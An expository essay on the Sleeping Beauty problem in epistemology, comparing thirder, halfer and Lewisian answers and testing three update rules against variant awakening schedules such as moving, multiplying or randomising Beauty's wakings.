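# Does It Matter When Sleeping Beauty Is Woken? Awakening Schedules and Credence in Heads

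## The standard case and three rules for answering it

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle in epistemology, the theory of knowledge and rational belief. Researchers put a woman, Beauty, to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, using a drug to erase her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Most writers on the problem answer 1/2 or 1/3, and are called halfers and thirders respectively.

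Elga (2000) introduced the case to a wide philosophical audience in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* and argued for 1/3. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had published a version in an economics journal in 1997, without choosing between the two answers. Robert Stalnaker, who had learned of such examples from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff, gave the problem its name. In a 2017 survey, *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy*, Winkler counted about a hundred articles on the problem.

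Many of those articles change the awakening schedule (or protocol), the rule that determines, for each result of the toss, which days Beauty wakes and what the researchers tell her. She knows this rule in advance. Two people who both answer 1/2 in the original case can disagree when the schedule changes slightly, so the variants help test the reasoning behind an answer. They also raise the question of whether her answer should depend on such details at all.

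### The Classic schedule

Button, Rothschild and Spectre (2024), in *Too clever by halving*, call the standard version Classic. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and a fair coin decides what happens next:

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | awake | asleep |
| Tails | awake, then forgets | awake |

All the possible wakings feel alike to Beauty, and she knows the whole setup. Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, adds that the experiment ends on Wednesday, when she wakes in a noticeably different room and so can't mistake that waking for one of the others. Elga points out that the problem doesn't require a real drug, only that Beauty believes the setup is as described.

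When she wakes, she has three possibilities to consider: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, and tails and Tuesday. She must decide how to divide her confidence among them.

### Credence, and where one is in the world

A credence is a degree of belief, measured from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). On Sunday, Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 because the coin is fair. This follows from the Principal Principle, the norm that credences should match the known chances unless one has evidence about the outcome.

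"The coin landed heads" is a worldly proposition. It is about how the world is, and has the same truth value for everyone in that world. "Today is Monday" is a self-locating proposition, about where or when the subject is in the world. (Many papers call these "uncentered" and "centered", or "de dicto" and "de se".) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) compares self-locating ignorance to having a complete map without knowing where to put the "you are here" arrow. Its examples include John Perry's amnesiac, lost in the Stanford library, who reads a detailed account of the library and even a biography of himself but still doesn't know who or where he is. In Classic, tails-Monday and tails-Tuesday belong to the same world, so a complete history of the experiment would include both wakings but leave open which is happening now.

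The usual rule for changing credences is conditionalization. When someone learns E, her new credence in A is her old credence in A given E, which is P(A and E) divided by P(E). Someone who learns that a die has landed on an even number rules out one, three and five and rescales her credences in the other numbers, so her credence in a six rises from 1/6 to 1/3.

Conditionalization works well for propositions about the world but badly for self-locating ones. It never lowers a certainty, yet a person who is certain at nine o'clock that it is nine o'clock should not still be certain of it a minute later. Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, uses this example against David Lewis's early suggestion that decision theory could absorb self-locating beliefs almost unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a general consensus that the rule needs amending, but no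 agreement on how. Beauty has the same problem as the person watching the clock. On Sunday she is certain that it is Sunday, and on waking she has to give up that certainty and divide her credence between two other days, which standard conditionalization does not allow.

### The case for 1/2

Halfers argue that Beauty's credence in heads should stay at 1/2, as it was on Sunday, because she learns nothing that bears on the coin when she wakes. She already knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once, and she may even have known exactly what waking would feel like. Lewis defended 1/2 on this ground in a 2001 reply to Elga.

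Elga agrees that Beauty gets no new information, which he defines as evidence that rules out possible worlds not already ruled out, since both the heads world and the tails world contain a waking like this one. But he denies that a rational credence can change only through new information or some mental mishap. On Sunday, Beauty's location in time was irrelevant to heads, since her credence was 1/2 whether it was 1:01 or 1:02. When she wakes, her location is relevant, because if today is Tuesday the coin certainly landed tails. Her credence in heads is now a weighted average of her credence given Monday, which is 1/2, and her credence given Tuesday, which is 0, so it must fall below 1/2.

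Winkler lists several thirders who don't concede so much, including Cian Dorr and Terry Horgan. They hold that being conscious at a given moment can itself be information, even for someone who can't tell what moment it is. The halfer's premise is therefore less secure than it looks. Waking up clearly rules out no possible world, but it follows that Beauty learns nothing relevant only if self-locating evidence has no bearing on worldly propositions, which is roughly what the two sides disagree about.

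### The case for 1/3

The quickest argument for 1/3 is to count wakings. If the experiment is run 100 times, Beauty will wake about 150 times, about 50 of them after heads. Halfers reply that we should count tosses, half of which land heads. Halpern (2018), in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, attributes the disagreement to Beauty's not knowing what time it is. "Half the trials" and "half the times" amount to the same thing for someone who always knows the time, but not for Beauty, and frequencies alone can't settle which she should use.

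Arguments from betting have the same problem. Winkler imagines asking Beauty at each waking whether she will accept a bet that loses her 3 dollars if the coin landed heads and gains her 2 if it landed tails. The bet has an expected value of 33 cents if her credence in heads is 1/3, and an expected loss of 50 cents if it is 1/2. Accepting is the better policy, since over the whole experiment she gains 4 dollars on tails and loses only 3 on heads. But Frank Arntzenius gave halfers a good answer, which Button and colleagues restate using a case without sleep or drugs. Someone bets on an ordinary fair coin under the rule that the bet counts twice if it lands tails. She should quote odds of 1/3 on heads, even though she knows the probability is 1/2.

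Elga's main argument uses neither frequencies nor bets. It goes by way of two things Beauty might learn after waking.

- Suppose she learned that the coin landed tails. She would then know that she was in tails-Monday or tails-Tuesday. The two feel the same, and exactly the same worldly propositions are true in both, so she should give them equal credence. Since that is what she should think on learning tails, it is also how she should weigh them against each other beforehand: P(tails-Monday) = P(tails-Tuesday).
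- Suppose she learned instead that it is Monday. The researchers need the result only to decide about Tuesday, so they could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, and Elga takes it that the timing makes no difference to what she should believe. Her credence in heads would then be her credence that a fair coin, about to be tossed, will land heads. That is 1/2, which gives P(heads-Monday) = P(tails-Monday).

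All three possibilities are therefore equally likely, and since they sum to 1, each gets 1/3.

Halpern notes that the argument against 1/2 barely needs equal credence in the two tails wakings, though that looks like its weakest assumption. If heads-Monday and tails-Monday have equal credence, heads can have credence 1/2 only if tails-Tuesday has credence 0. A halfer who thinks it might be Tuesday therefore has to resist Elga's claim about Monday, and there are two ways to do so.

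Lewis denied that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday. If she wakes with credence 1/2 in heads-Monday and 1/4 in each tails waking, then ruling out Tuesday leaves heads and tails in the ratio 2 to 1, and her credence in heads rises to 2/3. Monday is evidence for heads because a heads waking must be on Monday, while a tails waking is equally likely to be on Monday or Tuesday. The drawback is that she then has credence 2/3 that a fair coin lands heads, even though it may not have been tossed yet.

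The other way, which Halpern takes, is to agree that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she learns it is Monday, but to deny that anything follows about her earlier credences. He separates the probability of heads given that it is Monday from the probability of heads given that Beauty *learns* it is Monday. He illustrates the difference with an example of Richmond Thomason's. A man who thinks his wife is much cleverer than he is may be sure that, if she were unfaithful, he would never find out. His credence that he will learn of an affair is close to 0 given that there is one, but 1 given that he *learns* there is one.

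The distinction is real, but it is less clear that it helps here. Winkler objects that the two probabilities differ only if Beauty wasn't told in advance that she would learn the day. The general failure of conditionalization for self-locating beliefs doesn't settle the matter either, because it comes from propositions such as "it is nine o'clock", which stop being true as time passes. "Today is Monday" stays true from the moment she wakes until someone tells her so, so a halfer needs some further reason to drop conditionalization for those few minutes.

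Double halfers keep their credence in heads at 1/2 when they learn that it is Monday, while Lewisian halfers raise it to 2/3.

### Three rules

Credences for Classic don't determine credences for any other schedule. For that one needs a general procedure, and three are in play.

**The Thirder Rule** assigns each possible waking that fits the evidence the prior probability of its world, then rescales so that the total is 1. Halpern calls this the Elga approach. In Classic, all three wakings fit what Beauty knows when she wakes, and each belongs to a world with prior probability 1/2. The weights add up to 3/2, so each waking gets 1/3 after rescaling. If she then learns that it is Monday, tails-Tuesday is ruled out. The two remaining weights are equal, so heads gets 1/2.

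Under the **Halfer Rule**, Beauty first eliminates the worlds in which her present evidence never occurs and rescales her credence in the rest, and only then divides each world's credence among its wakings. Meacham defends this rule as compartmentalized conditionalization, and Halpern defends it as the HT approach, named after a model of knowledge in computing systems that he built with Mark Tuttle. In Classic, both worlds contain a waking like the present one, so Beauty eliminates neither and her credence in heads stays at 1/2. She then divides her 1/2 credence in tails between Monday and Tuesday, evenly if she has no reason to favor either day. (Meacham divides it in proportion to prior credences. Halpern and Tuttle preferred to leave the division undefined.) When she learns that it is Monday, she again eliminates neither world, because each contains a Monday waking. Her credence in heads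 stays at 1/2, and all her credence in tails moves to Monday.

**The Sampling Rule.** Under this rule, Beauty treats her present waking as a random draw from the wakings in the actual world and applies Bayes' rule. Conitzer describes this as specifying an evidential selection procedure, an account of how she came to have this evidence and not some other. The probability of her evidence in a given world is the share of that world's wakings in which she would have it. When she first wakes, the share is 1 in both worlds because every waking feels the same, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2. When she learns that it is Monday, the share is 1 in the heads world and 1/2 in the tails world. Multiplying by the priors gives 1/2 for heads and 1/4 for tails, so her credence in heads after rescaling is 2/3.

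| | Heads-Monday, on waking | Tails-Monday, on waking | Tails-Tuesday, on waking | Heads, after learning it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder Rule | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Halfer Rule | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Sampling Rule | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |

A little algebra makes the relations between the rules easier to see. Take a world with prior probability p that contains N wakings in all, n of which fit Beauty's present evidence. Before rescaling, that world gets the following weight:

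- Thirder Rule: p × n
- Halfer Rule: p if n is at least 1, and otherwise 0
- Sampling Rule: p × n/N

When Beauty first wakes in Classic, every waking fits her evidence, so n equals N and the two halfing rules give the same credences. When she learns that it is Monday, n is 1 in both worlds, and the Halfer Rule gives the same credences as the Thirder Rule. Halpern proves that the Halfer Rule and the Thirder Rule give the same credences exactly when every world that the evidence leaves possible contains the same number of wakings that fit the evidence. That number is always 1 for anyone who always knows what time it is, so these two rules can differ only for people who have lost track of time.

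### Who holds what

Elga is the best-known thirder, and Winkler judges that thirding has become the dominant view. Joel Pust, himself a halfer, concedes that most writers on the problem have argued for 1/3. Among halfers, the double variety is now much more common. Button and colleagues list ten authors who recommend it, including Halpern, Meacham, Pust and Nick Bostrom. Double halfers defend their view in different ways. Mikaël Cozic argues that conditioning is the wrong way for Beauty to revise her credence, while Patrick Hawley denies that she should be uncertain of the day. A double halfer about Classic therefore need not accept the Halfer Rule in every other case.

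The same caution applies even more to Lewis, whose argument was about the standard case. Meacham remarks that neither Lewis nor Elga gave an explicit general account of how self-locating beliefs should change, and reconstructs both men as conditionalizing over possible wakings from different starting points. The Sampling Rule generalizes Lewis's answer. It matches his credences in Classic, and Conitzer offers it as a rule a halfer might adopt, while noting that it has problems. If the rule fails under another schedule, Lewis could have replied that he never proposed it.

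Winkler mentions writers who belong to neither camp. Some think both answers are right, others think the question is badly posed, and a few hold only that the answer is below 1/2. The debate continues. Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, tries to refute halfing, as do Button and colleagues in a paper from the same year.

### The Reflection Principle

Both sides also appeal to Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, according to which, if you are certain what your rational future credence will be, you should have that credence now. For example, a doctor who is certain that she will rationally be 90 percent confident of a diagnosis tomorrow should be 90 percent confident of it today.

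Reflection seems to favor halfers. On Sunday a thirder can be certain that her credence in heads will be 1/3 on Monday. Reflection implies that her credence should already be 1/3 on Sunday, even though she knows the coin is fair, and nobody accepts that. Elga, who credits Ned Hall with noticing the conflict, concludes that Reflection is false. He thinks it fails even when restricted to people who get no new information and suffer no mental mishap, because Beauty hasn't yet taken the drug on Monday morning.

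Other thirders doubt that there is any real violation. Conitzer's reason is that Beauty can't tell Monday from Tuesday, so it seems illegitimate to consider her Monday credence by itself. She may well sleep through Tuesday, and if she could notice in her sleep that nobody had woken her, she would be certain of heads. (Counting that imaginary certainty, her expected credence in heads is 1/3 for Monday and 2/3 for Tuesday, which averages out to 1/2.)

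Winkler gives an example without drugs. Fred's town sounds a siren at seven in the morning if snow has closed the school. Fred wakes well before seven, has no clock, and thinks a snow day is as likely as not. As the silence goes on, his credence in a snow day falls, perhaps to 1/3 by 6:59. He can foresee this when he wakes, but a credence of 1/2 is still right for him then. At 6:59 he won't know what time it is, and for all he can tell, seven has already passed without a siren. If Reflection fails for Fred, it is hard to fault the thirder for violating it. The principle seems trustworthy only for future moments that the subject will recognize when they arrive.

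The Lewisian halfer can't use that defense. Suppose the researchers always tell Beauty on Monday what day it is. On Sunday she can be certain that, once she knows it is Monday, her credence in heads will be 2/3 however the coin has landed. Conitzer considers this arguably a more serious breach than the thirder's, and points to a Dutch book that Kai Draper and Joel Pust constructed from it. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the bettor considers individually fair but that together lose her money whatever happens. On Sunday she might pay 1.50 dollars for a ticket worth 3 dollars if the coin lands tails. On Monday, when her credence in heads is 2/3, she pays 2 dollars for a ticket worth 3 dollars if it landed heads. She has spent 3.50 dollars and will collect 3 dollars either way. To do the same to a thirder, a bookmaker would have to offer the second bet only on Monday, without telling her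 the day. He would then be exploiting knowledge that she lacks, and she might infer from the offer that it is Monday.

So halfers cite Reflection against thirders, who can use it with better reason against Lewis. In Classic, only the Halfer Rule satisfies Reflection both when Beauty wakes and after she learns that it is Monday. This counts in the rule's favor, provided it remains true when the schedule changes.

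### What a credence may depend on

The three rules differ on which features of a schedule a rational credence may depend on. Under the Thirder Rule, it depends only on the wakings that fit Beauty's present evidence and the probabilities of the worlds that contain them. Under the Halfer Rule, it depends on whether a world contains any such wakings, but not on how many. Under the Sampling Rule, it also depends on wakings that she can tell apart from the present one, because she treats the present one as drawn from a pool that includes them.

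Philosophers have looked for trouble by changing four things in Classic:

- the day of a waking, which the researchers can move or leave to a second coin;
- the number of wakings that follow heads or tails;
- the certainty of waking, so that after some tosses she might sleep through the whole experiment;
- what happens on the other days, for instance whether she sleeps through Tuesday after heads or wakes to hear the result.

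## Moving a waking to another day, or adding more of them

The smallest change to Classic moves one waking to another day and keeps the number of wakings the same. In the version that Button and colleagues call Tuesday, Beauty still wakes on both days after tails, but after heads she sleeps through Monday and wakes on Tuesday.

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | asleep | awake |
| Tails | awake, then forgets | awake |

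When Beauty wakes, her three possibilities are heads-Tuesday, tails-Monday and tails-Tuesday. Under the Thirder Rule, each gets 1/3. Under the Halfer Rule and the Sampling Rule, heads-Tuesday gets 1/2 and each tails waking gets 1/4. These are the same figures as in Classic, with heads-Tuesday in place of heads-Monday, because none of the rules depends on the date of a waking. Button and colleagues say they cannot see how any halfer could find a relevant difference between the two schedules.

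### What she learns from the date

The date matters once she learns it. In Classic she is sure to wake on Monday, so learning that it is Monday leaves both outcomes open, while learning that it is Tuesday proves tails. Under the Tuesday schedule she is sure to wake on Tuesday and wakes on Monday only after tails, so learning that it is Tuesday leaves both outcomes open, and learning that it is Monday proves tails.

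Suppose the researchers tell her, under the Tuesday schedule, that it is Tuesday.

- Thirder Rule: heads-Tuesday and tails-Tuesday remain, each with weight 1/2, so heads gets 1/2.
- Halfer Rule: both worlds contain a Tuesday waking, so she eliminates neither. Heads stays at 1/2, and all her credence in tails moves to tails-Tuesday.
- Sampling Rule: all the wakings in the heads world are on Tuesday, but only half of those in the tails world. The weights are 1/2 and 1/4, so heads gets 2/3.

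If they tell her instead that it is Monday, no heads waking fits, and all three rules give heads 0.

| Credence in heads | Classic, told "Monday" | Classic, told "Tuesday" | Tuesday, told "Monday" | Tuesday, told "Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder Rule | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Halfer Rule | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Sampling Rule | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

Her credence about what day it is, before anyone tells her, changes too. A thirder's credence that it is Monday is 2/3 in Classic and 1/3 in Tuesday. For both kinds of halfer, it is 3/4 in Classic and 1/4 in Tuesday.

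### When the coin has to fall

The two schedules look symmetrical so far, except in how late the researchers can toss the coin. In Classic they wake Beauty on Monday whatever happens, so they can leave the toss until Monday night. Under the Tuesday schedule they have to know on Monday morning whether to wake her, so they must toss the coin before then. Button and colleagues don't discuss this difference, so readers have to work out its consequences from what others have written about Classic.

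It helps the Lewisian halfer first. In Classic, her credence of 2/3 in Heads can be about a coin that nobody has tossed yet, which Winkler calls a hard position to maintain. The Principal Principle forbids this credence unless she has what Lewis called inadmissible evidence. Bostrom (2006), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, explains that Lewis made this exception for cases such as oracles and time travel, where information about the future doesn't come through present chances. Lewis had to count "it is Monday" as the same kind of evidence, and he did, because Beauty learns from it, about the future, that "she is not now in it".

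Under the Tuesday schedule, a Lewisian can treat the date as evidence about the coin without claiming any strange insight into the future. Once a coin has landed, as Bostrom notes, the chance of heads is either 1 or 0. Beauty doesn't know which, so she can no longer base a credence of 1/2 on the present chance, and ordinary evidence about how the coin fell could change her credence. Whether the date is such evidence remains in dispute.

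Moving the waking also weakens the argument from Reflection. In Classic, a Lewisian foresees that her credence in heads will reach 2/3, and it does so before anyone has altered her memory. Under the Tuesday schedule, she reaches 2/3 on Tuesday, and a bookmaker could still sell her the same losing pair of tickets. But if the coin landed tails, she has forgotten a waking by then. Bostrom points out that nobody should follow Reflection when they suspect memory loss, so she has an excuse for violating it that she lacks in Classic.

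Most of the case against 2/3 still holds, though. Winkler offers an example as a rephrasing of the original problem, but it really has the structure of Tuesday. In hospital experiments with a new sleeping pill, half the subjects slept through the night. The other half woke once, went back to sleep, and had forgotten it by morning. Bob takes the pill, wakes, and sees that it is morning. Thirders and double halfers say his credence that the pill worked should be 1/2, as it was when he swallowed it. A Lewisian has to say 2/3, even though everyone who takes the pill wakes in the morning and only half of them have slept through the night.

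Halfers reply that one should count tosses, not wakings, but this doesn't help them here, because there is exactly one morning per pill, just as there is exactly one Tuesday waking per toss. A Lewisian could still insist that frequencies over many patients don't fix the right credence for one, but that would rule out the most ordinary use of hospital statistics. The objection to Lewis works even if the coin has already been tossed, though an untossed coin makes it more vivid.

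Elga's argument for 1/3 depends more heavily on the timing. It requires a coin toss on Monday night, which no version of the Tuesday schedule has. To reach 1/3 there, he could argue that moving the heads waking makes no difference to what Beauty should believe when she wakes. Or he could argue that she was sure to wake on Tuesday, so learning that it is Tuesday gives her no evidence about the coin. Both premises are plausible, but his original argument used neither.

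Some halfers reject even the first step, that the timing of the toss is irrelevant in Classic. Burock (2022), in *Sleeping Beauty Remains Undecided*, holds that a Beauty who learns it is Monday should have credence 1/2 in heads if the toss is still to come and 2/3 if it has already happened. He objects that Elga conditions on its being Monday but leaves out the fact that nobody has tossed the coin yet. This objection seems mistaken, because if Beauty knows that the toss is on Monday night, "it is Monday" and "the toss is still to come" are true at exactly the same wakings, so adding the second to the first changes nothing. A halfer can still fairly question whether the result carries over to a toss on Sunday.

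Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, explores that question with a variant in which the researchers toss the coin on Sunday but use the result only to decide whether to wake Beauty on Tuesday. Zhang calculates that learning it is Monday should raise her credence in heads to 2/3. But the calculation starts from credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which Elga disputes, so it shows only that the Lewisian position is consistent.

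Zhang also compares thirders to the mathematician d'Alembert, who thought the probability of at least one heads in two tosses was 2/3. He treated the three possible cases (heads at once, tails then heads, tails twice) as equally likely, but the first has probability 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. The comparison is a weaker objection than it looks, because d'Alembert's cases exclude one another and each has a known chance. Tails-Monday and tails-Tuesday both happen in the same run of the experiment, and the setup assigns no chance to its being Monday.

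Anyone who thinks the timing of the toss matters may have to treat Classic and Tuesday differently. Burock quotes Alastair Wilson as saying that halfers must distinguish a Sunday toss from a Monday toss, with halfing correct for the first and thirding for the second. On that view Beauty's credence on waking is 1/3 in Classic when the toss is on Monday night, but always 1/2 under the Tuesday schedule, where the toss can't be left until Monday night. This is the sort of difference that Button and colleagues couldn't see. A drawback is that her credence in Classic then depends on which evening the researchers pick for the toss, although she would wake on the same days either way. Elga and Lewis disagreed about Beauty's credence, but both thought the choice of evening irrelevant. Bostrom also thinks it irrelevant, and remarks in a related case that one could replace the coin with the question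 of whether the trillionth digit of π is even.

Karlander and Spectre, in *Sleeping Beauty Meets Monday*, argue much as Halpern does that in Classic, a halfer who conditionalizes can stay at 1/2 on learning that it is Monday only if she was already certain of it. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, calls a view that recommends this certainty steadfast halfing and credits Patrick Hawley with defending it. On this view, Beauty is sure on Sunday that her next waking will be on Monday, so when she next wakes she takes it to be Monday.

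Schwarz rejects the view because, after tails, Beauty would still be certain on Tuesday that it was Monday. The view satisfies both of the halfer's wishes in Classic, but the Tuesday schedule, which moves the heads waking by one day, gives another reason to reject it. If Beauty looks ahead from Sunday to her next waking, she expects it on Tuesday after heads and on Monday after tails. A steadfast halfer would therefore wake with credence 1/2 in heads-Tuesday, 1/2 in tails-Monday and 0 in tails-Tuesday. On learning that it was Tuesday, she would become certain of heads, which is absurd because she also wakes on Tuesday after tails.

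### A thousand wakings after tails

Adding a waking has a much larger effect than moving one, but only for thirders. Suppose Beauty wakes k times after heads and m times after tails, and all these wakings feel alike. The Thirder Rule gives heads a weight of k × 1/2 and tails a weight of m × 1/2, so her credence in heads is k/(k + m). In Classic, where k = 1 and m = 2, this is 1/3. Two wakings after each outcome would give 1/2, and three after heads and one after tails would give 3/4. Both halfing rules give 1/2 in every case, provided she wakes at least once after each outcome.

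The usual extreme case has one waking after heads and many after tails. *Stunned by Sleeping Beauty* (2024) gives heads a credence of 1/10 when there are nine tails wakings, and *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) gives the general result of 1/(N + 1) for N tails wakings. In *The end of Sleeping Beauty's nightmare*, Groisman (2008) describes a version with 365 wakings after tails and one after heads, on an arbitrary day of the year. The Thirder Rule gives heads a credence of 1/366, whichever day the heads waking falls on.

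With 1,000 tails wakings, and the single heads waking on the first day, the figures are as follows.

| | Heads, on waking | First day, on waking | Heads, after learning it is the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder Rule | 1/1,001 | 2/1,001 | 1/2 |
| Halfer Rule | 1/2 | 1,001/2,000 | 1/2 |
| Sampling Rule | 1/2 | 1,001/2,000 | 1,000/1,001 |

Beauty's credence in heads shouldn't change if we add days on which she sleeps. Burock argues that such days should be a problem for thirders who reach 1/3 by treating being awake as evidence. If Beauty sleeps for seven days after the heads waking and divides her prior 1/2 in heads evenly among the eight days, each gets 1/16, while each of the two tails days gets 1/4. Conditioning on being awake then gives heads 1/9, and adding more days of sleep lowers it further. But these priors are mistaken, because the same eight days also pass if the coin lands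 tails. If she spreads each half of her credence evenly over all eight days, one of the three equally likely wakings is a heads waking, and the answer is 1/3 again.

Bostrom objects that the thirder position gives unbelievable answers in extreme cases. In Extreme Sleeping Beauty, Beauty wakes on Monday and, if the coin lands tails, on a million later days. A thirder's credence in heads on waking is then 1/1,000,002. Bostrom thinks this makes the thirder too confident that a fair coin, still to be tossed, will land tails.

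The thirder can answer that this misdescribes her confidence. In the case with 1,000 tails wakings, her credence that it is the first day is 2/1,001, so she is almost sure that it is a later day and the coin has already landed. If she learned that it was the first day and the toss was still to come, her credence in heads would become 1/2, whereas a Lewisian who learned this would become nearly certain about the future toss.

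She can also point out that an outsider would reach the same figure. Both *Stunned by Sleeping Beauty* and *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* feature a visitor, Prince Probability, who opens Beauty's sealed laboratory and sees whether she is awake. Suppose he arrives on one of the 1,000 days, chosen at random. He was certain to find her awake if the coin landed tails, but had only a 1 in 1,000 chance if it landed heads. Finding her awake should therefore lower his credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/1,001, and nobody would think that presumptuous.

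Burock replies to analogies of this kind that the Prince might have found Beauty asleep and updated on that, but Beauty can never find herself asleep, so being awake isn't evidence for her. Winkler's example of a sleeping pill shows that this is wrong, because evidence can be good even when its opposite would have gone unnoticed. Alice takes the pill, wakes in the middle of the night, and knows at once that it has failed. If it had worked, she would have been asleep at that hour and learned nothing.

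*Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* gives a different thirder argument. Beauty's exact thoughts and sensations vary randomly from one waking to another, so two wakings give her current experience two chances to occur. With 1,000 wakings, the probability that it occurs at some point is nearly 1,000 times as high as with one, which lowers her credence in heads to about 1/1,001. The argument works only if the wakings differ in such details, because if they were perfect copies, the experience would be certain to occur after either outcome.

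Zhang replies on behalf of halfers that thirders mistake the weight of an outcome for its probability. If a game pays 1 dollar for heads and 1,000 for tails, only one dollar in 1,001 comes from heads in the long run, but that is no reason to doubt that the coin is fair. Zhang also describes Groisman's example, in which someone puts one green ball in a box after heads and two red balls after tails. Over many tosses, a green ball goes in half the time, but only a third of the balls in the box are green. Groisman compares Beauty's question to drawing a ball, while Zhang compares it to putting one in. Adding more red balls after tails widens the gap between the two figures but doesn't show which one Beauty's credence should follow.

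### Bostrom's hybrid view

Bostrom strengthens the objection by replacing extra wakings with extra people. If tails led the researchers to create a million duplicates of Beauty, each waking in a state just like hers, the same reasoning would again give heads a credence of 1/1,000,002. He then imagines physicists who have narrowed their options to two theories. One implies a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. Before the physicists can run the deciding experiment, a "presumptuous philosopher" announces that the second theory is about a trillion times more likely. Bostrom thinks a thirder has to agree, at least if all the observers share the thirder's subjective state. Some thirders, including Brian Kierland and Bradley Monton, treat duplicating a person differently from waking the same person again. That would block the extension to cosmology, but not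 the original objection about a million wakings.

Bostrom also criticizes Lewis's view, using a case he calls High Roller. Beauty learns that it is Monday and that a fair coin will be tossed ten times. If it lands heads every time, she wins 1,000 dollars and the experiment ends. Otherwise she loses 100,000 dollars and is woken every day for a million days in all, with no memory of earlier days. The prior probability of ten heads is 1/1,024. By Bostrom's calculation, a Lewisian who knows it is Monday should raise that probability to about 99.8 percent and expect to gain 798 dollars from the bet.

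This result also doesn't depend on a future toss. The experimenters could toss the coins beforehand, put the single waking on the last day, and offer the bet only then, after telling Beauty the date. A Lewisian would still accept, and would lose 1,023 times in 1,024. The number of bets can't explain these losses, since there is only one bet per experiment.

Bostrom therefore proposes a hybrid, which in Classic amounts to double halfing. His contribution is to explain why it doesn't violate conditionalization. He divides Beauty's life into short stretches that he calls agent-parts. The part that is awake on Monday without knowing the date is different from the part that has just learned it. Before the announcement, her credence in heads given that she is an ignorant part on Monday is 2/3. But she then learns that she is an informed part on Monday. This is a different self-locating proposition,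 to which she previously gave credence 0, so her earlier conditional credence doesn't apply.

The difficulty is that an informed part replaces an ignorant one whenever anyone learns anything. Bostrom accepts this and says that the change is usually harmless, so ordinary conditionalization works except in special cases such as Beauty's. He counts hers as special mainly because the alternatives lead to the presumptuous philosopher and the High Roller. Someone who can accept either of those results has little reason to agree with him.

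He also considers a bookmaker who takes the same drug as Beauty and so knows no more than she does. At each waking, the bookmaker offers a bet that pays her 10 dollars if it is Monday and the coin landed heads, and costs her 20 if it is Monday and the coin landed tails. Once both know that it is Monday, he offers another that pays her 15 dollars on tails and costs her 15 on heads. Both bets are fair by her credences, but together they lose her 5 dollars whichever way the coin lands. Bostrom answers much as Arntzenius did, that she may refuse the first bet because after tails she would be making it twice. But the second time is on Tuesday, when no money changes hands, so it is hard to see why the repetition should alter the odds she accepts.

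Another unusual feature of the hybrid view is that Beauty's credence depends on how many times the experiment is run. If the researchers run it two weeks in a row, and Beauty can't tell which week it is, her credence that this week's coin landed heads should be 5/12. All her wakings follow heads if both coins land heads, a third do if only one does, and none do if neither does, which gives 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 0. Burock gets the same figure as the expected proportion of heads wakings, and finds 31/80 for three weeks, with the value falling toward 1/3 as weeks are added. Bostrom welcomes this, since in a long series a third of the wakings that actually happen will follow heads. But it also means that Beauty will change her credence because the researchers plan to toss a second, unrelated coin next week, even though a million extra wakings after tails in a single run would not change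 it.

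## Putting the single waking on a random day

In Classic, Beauty's single waking after heads is on Monday, and in the Tuesday schedule it is on Tuesday. Button and colleagues combine the two in a schedule they call Toggled, which uses two fair coins. The main coin decides whether Beauty wakes once (heads) or twice (tails). The day coin matters only if the main coin lands heads, and it then decides whether she wakes on Monday or Tuesday.

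| Main coin | Day coin | Prior probability | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 1/4 | awake | asleep |
| Heads | Tails | 1/4 | asleep | awake |
| Tails | Either | 1/2 | awake, then forgets | awake |

As before, all the wakings feel alike and Beauty knows the setup. The question is still about the main coin, so "heads" below means that the main coin landed heads. Button and colleagues use the second coin in an argument meant to refute every kind of halfer.

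### Where the schedule comes from

Karlander and Spectre described the same arrangement in 2010, with the coins in the opposite order. One coin determines the day Beauty wakes if she wakes only once, and the other determines whether she wakes once or twice. (Levi Spectre coauthored both papers.) They wanted to show that Beauty learns something when she wakes.

In Classic, a halfer can say that Monday was always going to be a waking day, but with two coins, neither day was certain to be one. When Beauty wakes on a Monday, she learns that she is awake on that day, though she doesn't know which day it is. Karlander and Spectre imagine a skeptic who tells her that she has learned nothing, because she knew all along that she would wake at some point. She can reply that if he told her only the date, she could rule out one result of the two tosses. The date alone isn't enough for that, so she must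 already have learned that she is awake today. They argue that Classic is a more complicated case of the same kind, because there too she can't rule out that today is Tuesday, and whether she woke on Tuesday depended on the coin.

They also consider an objection. On Sunday, Beauty could give a name to the last day on which she will wake. She would know that this day is a waking day, so it seems she should raise her credence in tails at once. They reply that a day picked out in this way had to be a waking day, so she learns nothing from its being one. But when she wakes and thinks of "this day", she is thinking of a day she might have slept through.

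Karlander and Spectre's calculation for Classic starts from Beauty's credence q that today is Monday, leaving aside the fact that she is awake. The chance that she is woken is 1 on Monday and 1/2 on Tuesday, so by Bayes' rule her credence in tails should be 1/2 divided by q + (1 − q)/2. They set q at 1/2, which gives 2/3 for tails and 1/3 for heads. A halfer can get 1/2 from the formula only by setting q at 1, but can also object that Beauty never has a credence like q, since she can't think about the day without being awake.

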